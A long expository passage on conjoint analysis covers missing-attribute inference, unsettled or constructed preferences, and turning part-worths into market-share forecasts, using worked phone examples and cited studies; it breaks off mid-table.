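Bradlow, Hu and Ho (2004), in *Modeling behavioral regularities of consumer learning in conjoint analysis*, extended a mathematical model of how people fill in missing attribute levels. They had developed it for partial-profile surveys, which show some attributes in one question and others in the next. In the model, a person guesses a missing level from the levels of that attribute in products they have already judged, giving more weight to products that resemble the current one on other attributes. Suppose someone has judged a $600 phone with a three-year battery and a $400 phone with a two-year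 battery. If the next phone costs $600 and its battery life is missing, they will lean towards three years.

Bradlow and colleagues tested the model and found that the relative importance of attributes could shift when people judged incomplete descriptions, and that the order of the products mattered. They could also change people's guesses by changing what they knew about the product category beforehand.

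In *When Absence Begets Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Alba and Cooke (2004) welcomed the attempt but doubted that one process could describe everyone. Whether people guess, and what they guess, probably depends on how they understand the task, how much effort guessing takes and what they gain from it, and what they already believe about how attributes go together. Alba and Cooke also questioned how well the model would work for attributes with a realistic range of levels. In reply, Bradlow and colleagues clarified the model, added several rules for filling gaps and new ways to measure how closely two products match, and proposed further tests in real settings.

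The objection about existing beliefs matters most for an attribute that the survey never shows. People can't remember its level from an earlier question, so any guess must come from what they believed before the survey. Adding rules makes the model more flexible, but an analyst would still need to find out what those beliefs are.

### When one attribute causes another

People may also link two attributes because one causes the other. Suppose a survey about environmental policies asks about endangered species but not habitat loss. People may then treat the species attribute as a sign of wider environmental damage. If a longer version of the survey describes habitat loss separately, part of the value they placed on species should move to the new attribute.

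Suppose protecting a species is worth $100 in the shorter survey and $70 in the longer one. An analyst who kept the $100 and added a separate prediction for habitat would double-count up to $30.

The shorter survey may still give a reasonable value for a whole policy if the habitat and the species change together as people expect. It would be less reliable for a policy that protects one species without improving its habitat.

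### Adding a question to a health survey

Health researchers face this problem when they extend the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The version with three levels per dimension can describe 243 health states. Health economists use values for those states to decide whether treatments are worth their cost. The questionnaire doesn't mention hearing or sight, so researchers have tried adding dimensions, which they call bolt-ons.

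Yang, Rowen and colleagues (2015), in *An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three "Bolt-On" Items*, interviewed 300 people in South Yorkshire, divided into four groups of 75. One group valued ordinary EQ-5D states, and the others valued states that also mentioned hearing, vision or tiredness. People compared ten years in a given state with a shorter life in the best state of health. If someone thought seven years in the best state was as good as ten in the given state, the given state had a value of 0.7.

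The table shows the average values for the hearing group beside those for the group that saw no extra dimension.

| Problems on the five dimensions | Hearing not mentioned | No hearing problems | Moderate hearing problems | Severe hearing problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Severe | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Saying that a person had no hearing problems raised the value of the moderate state from 0.71 to 0.80. Perhaps people had assumed that someone with moderate problems on all five dimensions would be hard of hearing too. But the value was also higher, at 0.77, when the description said the person had moderate hearing problems, which is harder to explain that way. Different groups of people valued the different descriptions, and Yang and colleagues made 27 such comparisons, so one or two could have reached statistical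 significance by chance.

The figures also give a rough check on the weights of the existing dimensions. The moderate and severe states differ only in pain and anxiety, which are both one level worse in the severe state. The severe state's value is 0.30 lower than the moderate state's when the description doesn't mention hearing, and 0.40 lower when it rules out hearing problems. The sample is too small to show whether the weights really changed, and with only three basic states Yang and colleagues couldn't estimate a separate weight for each dimension.

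Yang and colleagues did find that the effect of an added dimension depends on the health state it is added to. Severe vision problems reduced the value of the mild state by 0.25, from 0.94 to 0.69, but that of the severe state by only 0.09. They conclude that subtracting the same amount from every state is probably inadequate. *Measurement properties of the EQ-5D*, a review of studies in older people, likewise says that using bolt-ons (added dimensions) in economic evaluations would require new valuation studies. The equivalent for a phone maker would be to run a new survey that covers the casing and the old attributes together, rather than add a value for the casing to the old results.

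### Finding out what people assumed

The simplest check is to ask people what they assumed. Asking the people who make the choices could make them think about an attribute they would otherwise have ignored, so Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, asked a separate group. They recruited about 4,500 Americans and randomly divided them into three groups. One group chose between imaginary candidates for mayor whose party was shown, another chose without seeing the party, and the third guessed the party of candidates for whom it was not shown.

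People guessed that 70% of Black candidates were Democrats, compared with 55% of Hispanic, 45% of Asian and 30% of white candidates. Multiplying the differences between these percentages by the effect of party on the first group's choices gives the part of race's effect that comes from guesses about party. For example, suppose a voter is 20 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who is a Democrat. People were 40 points more likely to guess that a Black candidate was a Democrat than that a white candidate was, so the guesses would add 0.4 × 20 = 8 points to a Black candidate's support relative to a white candidate's.

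In the study, such guesses accounted for most of the effect of race. They helped non-white candidates among Democratic respondents and hurt them among Republicans, so averaging over all respondents would have hidden much of the effect. Guesses about a phone's durability could likewise bias some buyers' part-worths much more than others'.

The last group provides a test of the method, because the combined estimates should match the choices of people who didn't see a party. Many of them did, but among Democratic respondents the estimates implied a larger gap between Black and white candidates than the choices showed. Perhaps people rely on stereotypes more when they have to name a party than when they are only choosing a candidate.

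The phone maker could ask a separate group how long phones at various prices would last. If the guesses rise by six months for each extra $100, and a year of life is worth 0.6, then the price coefficient includes 0.3 per $100, or 0.003 per dollar, for expected lifespan. Subtracting 0.003 from −0.017 gives a corrected coefficient of −0.02. The correction depends on the accuracy of the 0.6, so the analyst should try several plausible values.

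Another check is to state the missing attribute's level. Sawtooth Software's *Partial Profile Designs* suggests wording such as "Please assume that these toasters differ only on the features shown," but warns that people may not do so. Giving a specific level, such as four years of life for every phone, leaves people less to guess. Brand names may need particular care. According to Sawtooth Software's *Reexamining the No-Choice Option in Conjoint Analysis* (2025), not knowing about competing products and prices changed people's part-worths for brands but not for other features.

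Stating more can also make a survey less realistic. Aklin and colleagues point out that many American cities leave party off the ballot in mayoral elections, so a survey that lists each candidate's party may predict votes there less accurately. A phone maker should state durability in its survey if it plans to advertise durability or wants to add a separate value for it.

The maker can also give one version of the survey that states durability and one that doesn't to randomly chosen groups, then compare the coefficients. It has to adjust for scale first, since Islam and colleagues found that people choose less consistently when they see more attributes. In this invented example, stating durability reduces the scale by 10%:

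| | Durability missing | Durability stated | Stated, adjusted for scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra storage | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Owner repair | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Each extra dollar | −0.017 | −0.018 | −0.020 |

Storage is a poor clue to how long a phone will last, so the fall in its coefficient from 0.80 to 0.72 probably reflects scale alone. Dividing the second column by 0.9 corrects for this and reveals the change in the price coefficient. Without the adjustment, the price coefficient hardly changes, and the analyst could easily conclude that nobody had been guessing how long the phones would last.

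A difference that remains after this adjustment may have a cause other than guessing. Earlier research had found that a candidate's political experience had a different effect when the survey showed the candidate's party, and Aklin and colleagues expected guesses about party to explain this. They found the same kind of difference, but the guesses explained very little of it. Experience may matter more or less to voters who know a candidate's party. Similarly, phone buyers might mind a high price less once they know that a phone will last, even if they had never used price to guess durability. If the separate group's guesses don't rise with price, this change in how much price matters is the more likely explanation, and subtracting 0.003 would be a mistake.

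## Judging whether people have a settled value to predict

A phone buyer asked what a recycled casing is worth will usually name a figure, even if they had never thought about it. Suppose an analyst predicted $20 and the buyer says $5. Perhaps the buyer has disliked the feel of recycled plastic for years and the analyst missed it. Or perhaps the buyer had no opinion, made up the $5 on the spot, and would have said $15 the next day. More data about the buyer could have revealed their opinion only if they already had one.

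When people haven't yet formed a value, it isn't obvious what a correct prediction would be. An imaginary buyer of the phone that reads blood sugar says the sensor is worth $80 when they first hear of it and $30 after reading how often it needs calibrating. After a year of use, they would pay only $10 to keep it. A prediction of $30 is $50 too low, exactly right or $20 too high, depending on which amount counts as the buyer's value.

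What to predict depends on what the prediction is for. If people buy a product after a glance at the box, their first answer may be the best guide to sales. People read reviews before they spend $600 on a phone, so a phone maker probably wants the answer they would give after learning about the attribute. A shopping assistant that acts for its owner should prioritize satisfaction after use, which is the hardest of the three to observe because the owner only uses the phone they bought.

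### Constructed or discovered

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a test that settled preferences should pass, called invariance, which requires that a preference not depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. If a preference does depend on these things, no utility function can represent it, and neither can part-worths, which are pieces of a utility function. People fail this test in well-known experiments with gambles. Many choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but demand more money to give up the gamble on the large prize.

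Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive consumer choice processes* that such results are normal. In their account, people can only process so much information, so they often have no well-defined preferences and construct them with whatever strategy suits the task. Payne and Bettman had developed this view with Eric Johnson in the early 1990s. The view is a problem for conjoint analysis, which assumes that respondents know what they like, as Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) point out in *Constructing Stable Preferences*.

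Charles Plott proposed an alternative in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people do have underlying tastes, but they choose short-sightedly in unfamiliar situations and learn what they like through repeated choices and feedback. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Itamar Simonson (2008) defends stable preferences on different grounds. He accepts that construction often matters, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute levels and trade-offs. For example, someone may have no idea whether they would like a "medium" pillow and still sleep much better on one pillow than another. According to *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008), Simonson also thinks researchers often chose methods likely to produce construction effects, and so overstated their size.

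Replying to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008) say that preferences can be both constructed and stable. Presumably someone who builds an answer from the same materials each time will keep getting the same answer. Bettman and colleagues also find Simonson's idea of an "inherent" preference unclear, and note that context can change both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they actually enjoy it.

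An experiment could help to separate these views. The phone maker tells half of a group that the casing contains old fishing nets and the other half that it contains reclaimed plastic, both of which are true. The first half gives an average value of $20 and the second $8. Everyone then uses the phone for a month and answers again. If people discover their tastes through use, the averages should converge. If they construct a value whenever someone asks, the gap should persist, or reappear whenever the wording changes. But a persistent gap wouldn't be conclusive, because the fishing-net story might have made people enjoy the casing more.

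There is evidence both for and against settled values. While people choose between options with several attributes, the weights they give the attributes shift to favour the option they are about to pick. In experiments that repeated the task six to eight weeks later, the weights had returned to near their original levels, and then shifted again to support the new choice. That looks like a settled taste that is temporarily distorted during the choice. However, *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes the research on lasting effects as mixed, with some reports of constructed preferences that persisted for years.

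Stable preferences don't prove that people have discovered what they like, either. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) models people who learn their taste for a good only by consuming a minimum amount of it, which means giving up something they already know they like. Because they try goods that look promising, they correct any excess optimism, but they may never try a good they wrongly expect to dislike, so that mistake can persist. One of the three economists avoided celeriac for years because she thought it would taste bad, then found she liked it.

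In this model, people's choices eventually stop changing, but they don't always match the person's true tastes. Learning is least likely for goods that are rare, expensive or only available in large quantities, and for people who are poor, impatient or averse to risk. An online experiment confirmed nearly every prediction that Delaney and colleagues could test, though people made more mistakes than the theory implied. Phones are expensive and people buy them only every few years, so a buyer who suspects that recycled plastic cracks could give it the same low value in every survey for a decade and be wrong each time.

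### Products unlike anything people have used

Marketing researchers distinguish improvements to familiar products from *really new products*. *Consumers' Response to Really New Products* (Feurer, Hoeffler and colleagues, 2021) reviews 53 papers and defines a really new product as one that revolutionises or creates a category and changes how people use such products. A refrigerator that cools food with sound waves doesn't qualify, despite its new technology, because people use it like any other refrigerator. A self-driving car does, because it changes what its owner has to do. By this definition, a recycled casing is an ordinary improvement to a phone, but a phone that reads blood sugar might be really new.

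One of the reviewers, Steve Hoeffler, had argued in 2003 that people are less certain how useful a really new product will be because they have nothing to compare it with. Later work divided this uncertainty into uncertainty about how well the product will perform, what other people will think of it, how hard it will be to learn and how it will feel to own. A buyer of the blood-sugar phone could be unsure about all four. An analyst who treats the buyer's answer like an answer about storage will be far too confident in it.

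Hoeffler suggested that analogies and mental simulation can partly resolve the uncertainty. A survey might compare the sensor to a smoke alarm, or ask people to picture a day with it, before asking what they would pay. But such exercises can also change the answer. In *Mental Simulation and Product Evaluation*, Zhao, Hoeffler and Zauberman (2011) compared imagining the process of using a product with imagining the outcome. They expected imagining the process to produce better evaluations when people were attending to their feelings, and the pattern to reverse when people naturally shifted their focus from the process to the benefits. A higher value after such an exercise may therefore reflect which part of the experience the survey brought to mind, and an analyst needs data on later purchases or satisfaction to tell whether the exercise made the answer more accurate.

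Even a label can have this effect. Feurer and colleagues describe research from when digital cameras were new, in which the first plausible category people heard strongly influenced what they expected and preferred. Calling the new phone a medical device rather than a fitness gadget could change its measured value before anyone learned anything about the sensor.

In some conjoint studies, researchers explain a product to respondents before measuring how they value it. Krieger, Green and colleagues (2003), in *Consumer evaluations of "really new" services*, did this for TrafficPulse, a subscription service with continuous updates on traffic, travel times and alternative routes. Subscribers would learn the service's advantages and drawbacks anyway, so it makes sense to explain both before asking what it is worth. However, the answers then depend on the explanation respondents were given.

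### More features before use, fewer after

People can also be confident and consistent before they use a product and still choose one that satisfies them less. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) found in *Feature Fatigue* that before using a product, people give more weight to its capability and less to its ease of use than they do afterward. In one study, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, participants were at first more inclined to choose a digital video player with 21 features than one with seven.

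An invented example shows how a change in weights can reverse a choice. Each player has scores out of ten for capability and ease of use. People give capability a weight of 0.6 and ease of use a weight of 0.4 before use, and the weights swap after use.

| | Capability | Ease of use | Value before use | Value after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 features | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 features | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

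Asking the same people again before they had used either player wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would prefer 21 features every time. Part-worths from ordinary surveys can contain the same bias, and so can predictions that a hierarchical model derives from them. These estimates may predict first purchases well but satisfaction badly.

In a mathematical model by Thompson and colleagues, a firm that also wants future sales does best with fewer features than would maximize initial sales, and the best number falls as future sales become more important. Rust advised buyers to try several products before choosing (Smith School of Business, 2006). Because preferences shift in a predictable direction with use, an analyst could also correct for the shift, using ratings that a group of people gave similar products before and after use.

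### How hard people think before answering

Finding out what one wants takes effort, and a survey gives people little reason to make it. Cao and Zhang (2020), in *Preference Learning and Demand Forecast*, built a method around this idea. They vary the *realization probability*, which is the chance that someone who says they will buy a product actually has to. In their model, the effort a person makes is

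effort = (r / c) × (E[max(v − p, 0)] − max(μ − p, 0))

up to a maximum of 1. Here r is the realization probability, c is how costly the effort is, p is the price, μ is what the person currently thinks the product is worth and v is what it is really worth to them. The bracket is how much better off they expect to be if they learn v before deciding. Effort is also the probability that they do learn it. Otherwise, they choose on the basis of μ.

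Suppose a buyer expects a blood-sugar sensor to be worth $50 to them, with a standard deviation of $20, and its price is $50. Buying without further thought has an expected gain of zero. If they knew the sensor's value to them, v, they would buy only when it was above $50, and their expected gain would be about $8. With c at 16, their effort is 0.5 if the purchase is certain to be real (r = 1), 0.25 if r is 1/2, less than 0.02 if r is 1/30, and zero if the question is hypothetical. At a price of $90, knowing v would be worth only 17 cents, because they would almost certainly decide not to buy. So people should think hardest about prices close to what they expect a product to be worth.

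People who don't learn v make mistakes in both directions, so μ varies more from person to person than v does. Demand based on μ therefore falls more slowly as the price rises, and a low-stakes survey makes people look less sensitive to price than they will be in a shop.

Cao and Zhang tested this in a mobile football game, where users could buy a package that gave them one of six players at random. They used four realization probabilities (0, 1/30, 1/2 and 1) and five prices, which made 20 groups of 271 users. They fitted the model to the groups at 1/30 and 1/2, then used it to predict demand when every purchase was real. They report that the data supported both the theory and the forecasts. An honest answer is the same at 1/30 as at 1/2, since nobody pays unless the lottery makes the choice real. A difference between those groups is better evidence of learning than a difference from the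 users at 0, who may exaggerate because their choice is hypothetical.

Dropout complicates the comparison. About 81% of users answered when the choice was hypothetical, but about 67% did when it could be real. Those who dropped out may have been less interested, though the researchers found no significant differences in the characteristics they checked.

Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025), in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, looked for the same kind of learning among people shopping for smartphones on a large Central Asian website. In 59% of cases, shoppers who reached the checkout page didn't go straight on to pay, although the page told them nothing new. The products they took to the checkout got cheaper with each attempt. Klein and colleagues estimate, using a model of the whole search, that shoppers underestimated their own sensitivity to price by 29.8% before their first checkout and by 19%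 after two.

Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, so an error of this size matters. If owner repair is really worth $25 to a buyer, the estimate would be $36 before the first checkout and $31 after two. However, the model treats the greater price sensitivity that follows checkout as the true one. Paying is unpleasant in itself, as the paper acknowledges, so the checkout page may have created some of the reluctance to spend instead of revealing it. To find out, someone would have to ask shoppers who settled for a cheaper phone whether they were happier with it a year later.

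### Simulating a future market

A researcher can try to give people information about a product before they would normally learn it. *Information acceleration* does this by using a multimedia computer to simulate a future market, where people choose what to look at and for how long. *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products* (Urban, Weinberg and Hauser, 1994) describes a study of a planned two-seat electric car. In 1991, the researchers asked people in Los Angeles to imagine that it was 1995. Participants read invented news articles about pollution and charging stations, walked around the car on screen, questioned a salesperson and watched actors play other customers. They then drove a petrol car converted to electric power.

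People who saw the electric car put their chance of buying it at 53% on average. The researchers adjusted this down to 24% by comparing it with the same people's answers about other cars they were considering. To check whether the imagined future had itself affected the answers, they had one group judge an economical petrol car in the 1995 scenario and another judge the same car in the present. The adjusted chance of buying was about 26% higher in the scenario (19%, compared with 15% without it).

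Urban and colleagues couldn't tell whether this increase fairly showed how much people would want the car once their tastes became greener, or whether the articles had made them feel they ought to want it. The manufacturer's managers decided to treat half of the increase as real. A judgement like this is hard to avoid when people haven't formed a value, because the information that helps them form one can also push them towards a particular one.

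The simulations seem to have been good substitutes for real encounters. Urban, Hauser and colleagues (1995), in *Validation and Lessons from the Field*, randomly assigned 177 people to see a sporty car in a computer showroom or a physical one, and found no significant difference in how likely they said they were to buy it. In a study of a blood-testing machine with 37 medical practices, a simulated technician had much the same effect on doctors as their own technician. Doctors in both groups became less keen as they learned more, which suggests that first answers may be unreliable, although the sample was so small that the decline could have been chance.

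A forecast for a new camera was a harder test. It missed monthly sales by an average of 27% up to May 1994, or by 5% after the researchers allowed for changes in price, advertising and distribution. After *Consumer Reports* criticised the camera's picture format, the error rose to 106% for the original forecast and 72% for the adjusted one. Participants in the simulation had read a much more favourable article. When the firm later showed the real article to 20 people and the simulated one to 22, those who read the real one were about a quarter as likely to say they would visit a shop to look for the camera. The simulation may have measured quite accurately what people would want if they learned what the firm expected them to.

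These studies cost between $100,000 and $750,000 each in the 1990s, so firms used them only for very large investments. Harz, Hohenberg and Homburg now recommend virtual reality to get similar insights early in product development. For a recycled casing, the phone maker could get much of the same insight by handing people a sample.

### Signs that a value is unsettled

The simplest check is to ask the same people the same question a few weeks later. Some will change their answers even if their tastes are settled, because choices are partly random. The buyer in the first example had a 57% chance of choosing the repairable phone, so the logit model implies a 49% chance that their two answers would differ. Even if the difference in utility were 2 instead of 0.3, that chance would be 21%. The analyst should therefore compare how often people switch on questions about the casing with how often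 they switch on equally close questions about a familiar attribute, such as storage. If they switch much more often on the casing, their values for it are probably less settled.

Asking people the same question twice also shows how accurately any method could predict their answers. If their stated values on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.5, and the random variation on each occasion is independent, no prediction can have a correlation above about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with the values from either occasion.

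Large effects of wording are another sign that people lack a settled value, but only if the wordings carry the same information. "Recycled" and "recycled, and as strong as new" are different claims, and people with settled tastes should value them differently. It also helps to vary the method of asking, for example by having some people choose between phones and others name a price for the casing. If the two methods imply values of $8 and $25, the average of $16.50 may not be a value that buyers would act on.

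Shifts after a trial are the most informative sign, because they can reveal that a stable value was mistaken. The maker should give samples to a random selection of people, including those who say they don't want one, since they are the least likely to find out on their own whether they'd like it. Suppose the average value people place on the casing rises by $6 after a month. If nearly everyone's value rose by about that much, the analyst can add $6 to the predictions for people who haven't tried it. But if half of them went up by $30 and the rest went down by $18, adding $6 would predict the average correctly but be wrong for almost every buyer.

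## Turning a predicted value into a demand forecast

A phone maker deciding how many phones to build needs to know how many people will buy one, and it can't work that out from a part-worth alone. The usual next step is a *share simulation*. The analyst lists the options buyers will have, adds up each person's part-worths for every option, turns the totals into choice probabilities with the logit formula, and averages the probabilities over people.

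Suppose the new phone matches a rival's phone in everything except its recycled casing. Give the rival a utility of zero, and assume that the buyer is equally drawn to the rival and to buying nothing, so not buying is also zero. The hierarchical model predicted a casing part-worth of 0.98 for a buyer who cares a lot about repairability. For that buyer,

P(new phone) = exp(0.98) / (exp(0.98) + exp(0) + exp(0)) = 2.66 / 4.66 = 0.57

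Among many such buyers, 57% would choose the new phone, about 21% the rival, and about 21% neither. Leaving out the option of not buying would raise the new phone's forecast share to 73%, because the simulation would then count people who would rather keep their old phone as buyers of one of the two.

The prediction of 0.98 had a standard deviation of 0.64. For one buyer, two standard deviations below the prediction is −0.30, which gives a probability of 27%, and two above is 2.26, which gives 83%. If the maker has 10,000 customers with the same prediction and unrelated errors, some predictions will be too high and others too low, and the average probability will still be about 57%. An error that affects everyone doesn't average out. If the people who answered questions about casings were unusually fond of recycling, so that every prediction is 0.3 too high, the true share is about 50% no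 matter how many customers there are.

### Setting the scale

Willingness to pay doesn't depend on how consistently people choose, but market shares do. If buyers in shops are twice as consistent as they were in the survey, the casing's part-worth doubles to 1.96 and the price coefficient doubles too, so the casing is still worth $49. But the new phone's share rises from 57% to 78%. If buyers are half as consistent as in the survey, the share is 45%.

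The scale of a survey can depend on details that look unimportant. Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, compared smartwatch surveys that differed in whether they used realistic images or only text, and in whether people had a real stake in their answers. The relative scale ranged from 0.35 to 1.00. If the phone survey's scale was at the top of that range and buyers' real choices were at the bottom, the 57% should have been 41%.

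An analyst can correct the scale by comparing the simulation with real market shares, but a new kind of product may have no comparable market. Hauser and colleagues instead gave people a later task that imitated a real purchase, and rescaled the part-worths to fit those choices. According to Hauser and colleagues, users of simulation software almost always keep the scale from the survey without correcting it.

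### Red buses and blue buses

The logit model also assumes that a new option draws proportionally from all existing options, even if it closely resembles one of them, which can distort the forecast. In the standard illustration, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour, which nobody cares about. Half of the commuters should keep driving, and 25% should take each bus. But the three options have equal utilities, so the logit model gives each a third, and the forecast share for buses rises from 50% to 67%.

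This happens because the logit model draws the random part of utility independently for each option, so a commuter with a low draw for the red bus can still get a high draw for the blue one. In reality, someone who avoids the red bus because it is crowded will avoid the blue bus for the same reason.

The phone simulation has the same problem. Before the launch, half of the people buy the rival phone and half buy nothing. Even if nobody cared about the casing, the model would give the new phone a third of the market, and the share of people buying a phone would rise from 50% to 67%. With a part-worth of 0.98, that share rises to 79%, because in the model the new phone draws equally from the rival's customers and from people who would have bought nothing.

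However, the error can also understate demand for the new product. If the two phones shared the same random draw, a buyer who liked the casing would never choose the rival over the new phone. The new phone's share would be 73%, above the logit model's 57%, although total phone sales would be 73% instead of 79%. The logit model overstates demand most clearly when a new option adds little to what people can already buy.

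One remedy is to let similar options share part of their random draw. Another is to let tastes vary from person to person, as a hierarchical model does. Suppose half of commuters prefer buses to cars by 5 units of utility and the other half prefer cars by the same amount. A logit model applied to each group separately still predicts equal overall shares for cars and the red bus. Adding the blue bus then raises the buses' combined share only from 50% to about 50.5%, because nearly all the commuters who prefer buses already took the red one and few of the others would take either.

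Chrysler's minivan shows how much the assumption can matter. The Dodge Caravan went on sale in 1984. By 1993 minivans had almost 10% of American car sales, while station wagons had fallen from about 10% to 3%, so buyers seem to have treated minivans as a replacement for station wagons. A logit model with identical tastes would have predicted that minivans would take customers from every vehicle in proportion to its popularity.

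Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, estimated how much better off the minivan made its first buyers. The measure is the money they would have needed in 1984 to be as well off without minivans on the market. He calculated it with four models, in 1982–84 dollars:

| Model | Average gain per minivan buyer |
|---|---|
| Plain logit | $13,652 |
| Logit with price coefficient corrected | $7,414 |
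| Same, with tastes that vary | $3,171 |
| Same, with data on who bought what | $1,247 |

Expensive cars tend to be better in ways the data don't record, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The second row corrects for this. The last row adds household survey data on buyers, such as the average size of families that bought minivans (3.86 people, compared with 2.58 in all households). The survey contained only 120 minivan purchases, but these were enough to estimate the tastes that mattered most.

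The plain logit estimate implies that people would have paid $22,374 on average for a van that cost under $9,000. It also implies that they valued the minivan's recorded features $81,469 less than those of their second choice, and bought it because of a random liking worth $95,121. In the last model, they valued the recorded features $851 more than those of their second choice, and the random liking was worth $396. A phone maker could check its own simulation the same way. If most of a new phone's predicted value comes from the random liking, the maker learns little about the phone from the forecast.

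### A constant that only sales can reveal

Petrin's models also contain a number for each vehicle that serves as an alternative-specific constant, representing the quality buyers could see but the data didn't record. He chose these numbers so that the predicted market shares matched the real ones.

In a plain logit model, the calculation takes one line:

constant = ln(option's share / share not buying) − utility of its measured attributes

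If 60% of people bought a phone, 40% bought nothing, and the phone's measured attributes were worth 0.3 in total, the constant would be ln(0.6 / 0.4) − 0.3, or about 0.1. A phone that isn't on sale has no market share, so nobody can estimate its constant this way. A survey can give a constant for a product it describes, but that constant leaves out whatever people will notice only in the shop or after buying.

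The forecaster therefore has to borrow a constant, as Train did for BART. In the phone example, the forecaster borrowed the rival's constant by assuming that the two phones match in everything but the casing. That assumption fails if the maker's brand is slightly less trusted, or if the new phone feels better in the hand. An error of 0.5 in the constant would change the share from 57% to 45% or 69%, depending on the direction of the error.

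### Joining a survey to purchase records

Survey answers cover attributes that aren't on sale yet, and purchase records show what people do when they spend their own money. *Reality Check* (Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg, 2008) combined the two for minivans. General Motors had surveyed 199 people interested in buying one. Each answered 12 questions by choosing one of three vans that differed in price, styling and brand, with no option to decline. Feit and colleagues added the purchases of 6,870 other people, who had each bought one of 12 minivan models during the 2004 model year.

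Earlier methods typically adjusted a survey model until its predicted shares matched actual market shares, which can change the wrong part-worths. *Reality Check* fits one model to individual choices from both the survey and the market. It assumes that people with the same characteristics have the same tastes on average, whether they answered the survey or bought a van, but it lets the scale differ between the two sources. The estimated ratio between the scales was 0.55. A ratio of that size would lower the phone's forecast from 57% to 46% if people chose less consistently in shops than in the survey, or raise it to 75% if they chose more consistently in shops.

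Feit and colleagues fitted the model to 2,356 of the buyers and predicted what the other 4,514 had bought. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the van a buyer chose. The average is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when a method assigns a very low probability to a van that someone chose.

| Method | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Survey and purchases, with buyers' characteristics | 11.7% |
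| Survey and purchases, without characteristics | 8.6% |
| Market shares alone | 8.4% |
| Survey alone | 7.0% |

Giving each of the 12 vans an equal chance would score 8.3%, so the survey alone did worse than guessing. The survey was wrong mainly about brands. Apart from the difference in scale, the purchases provided little evidence for changing the part-worths of price and styling, but they substantially changed those of many brands.

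Nearly all of the combined model's advantage over market shares came from the buyers' characteristics, and most of these were reasons for purchase that buyers ticked after buying. Someone who had just bought the brand with the best warranty was likely to tick "warranty". A forecaster predicting next year's sales wouldn't have that information, though a survey could ask shoppers beforehand what they want from a van. The test also involved new buyers of existing vans, so it couldn't show how well the method forecasts demand for a new product.

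Forecasts of new products are harder to check in public. Orme and Heft (1999), in *Predicting Actual Sales with CBC*, wrote that few published studies had shown conjoint analysis predicting actual sales, and blamed companies that have no incentive to publish their data. (Orme worked for a company that sells conjoint software.)

*Product launches with new attributes* (Ellickson, Lovett and Ranjan, 2019) provides one such check. A grocery chain planned to launch its own brand of Greek yoghurt in October 2011. That May, 510 members of its loyalty scheme completed a survey in which they chose between yoghurts that differed in brand, fat content, flavour, packaging, price, organic or all-natural ingredients, and added nutrients such as omega-3. The researchers combined the survey answers with the purchases of 4,288 randomly chosen customers at 79 stores between February and October.

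The model uses purchases to estimate how much people care about features already on sale, and the survey to estimate their tastes for new ones. The shoppers and the survey respondents didn't have to be the same people. The model allows for people being more sensitive to price in the shop than in the survey. It also allows for the survey over-representing keen customers, since everyone invited had bought Greek yoghurt in the previous six months.

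Ellickson and colleagues compared the forecasts with purchases made months later, after the launch, and found that the combined method was more accurate than the survey alone. Monash Business School's *What consumers really want* puts the improvement at 50%, but doesn't say how it measured accuracy or which method it used for comparison. This is a better test than the one with minivans, because the product wasn't on sale when the survey took place. But it covers only one launch of a cheap product in a category its buyers already knew well.

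The phone maker could use the same approach for its recycled casing. Sales records for ordinary phones would help it correct the price coefficient, the scale and the constants for existing brands. The records would contain nothing about recycled casings, so the 0.98 would still depend entirely on the people who answered questions about them. Petrin could check every part of his model against minivan sales only because minivans had already been on the market for years.

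### People who never see the phone

A share simulation assumes that everyone knows about every option and can buy it. Suppose that during the first year 40% of buyers hear of the new phone and 70% shop where it is sold. If the two are unrelated, only 28% of buyers can choose it, and its share falls from 57% to 16%. In a market of a million buyers, that is 160,000 phones instead of 570,000.

The inputs to this multiplication are forecasts too. They depend on how much the maker spends on advertising and how many shops stock the phone. The camera forecast by Urban and colleagues became far more accurate once they allowed for changes in price, advertising and distribution. Awareness may also be related to taste. If people who care about waste are the first to hear about a recycled casing, the 28% will include a higher share of enthusiasts than the market as a whole, and 16% will be too low.

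Availability can also shrink after launch. *Visual Conjoint AI's Potential to Transform Product Testing* (Sisodia, 2026) cites research showing that one in four new consumer products is no longer selling after a year, and as many as 40% are gone after two. A forecast for the second year should allow for the chance that shops have dropped the phone.

### What competitors do next

The 57% share also depends on the rival doing nothing. If the rival cuts its price by $25, its phone's utility rises by 0.5 and the new phone's share falls to 50%. If it copies the casing instead, the new phone's share falls to 42%.

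To predict such responses, analysts often look for an equilibrium, a set of prices at which no company could earn more by changing only its own price. Scale matters even more here than in a simple share simulation. When people choose more consistently, a small price cut wins more customers, so companies undercut each other and prices end up lower. Over the range of scales that Hauser and colleagues considered typical, the predicted price of a smartwatch varied by $158. Across the estimated 11.9 million Apple Watches sold in 2016, that difference would come to more than $1.8 billion in revenue.

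Scale can even change which product a company should make. Hauser and colleagues simulated a market in which one company already sells a silver watch and a second must choose between silver and gold. The figures are the second company's relative profits.

| | Also sell silver | Sell gold |
|---|---|---|
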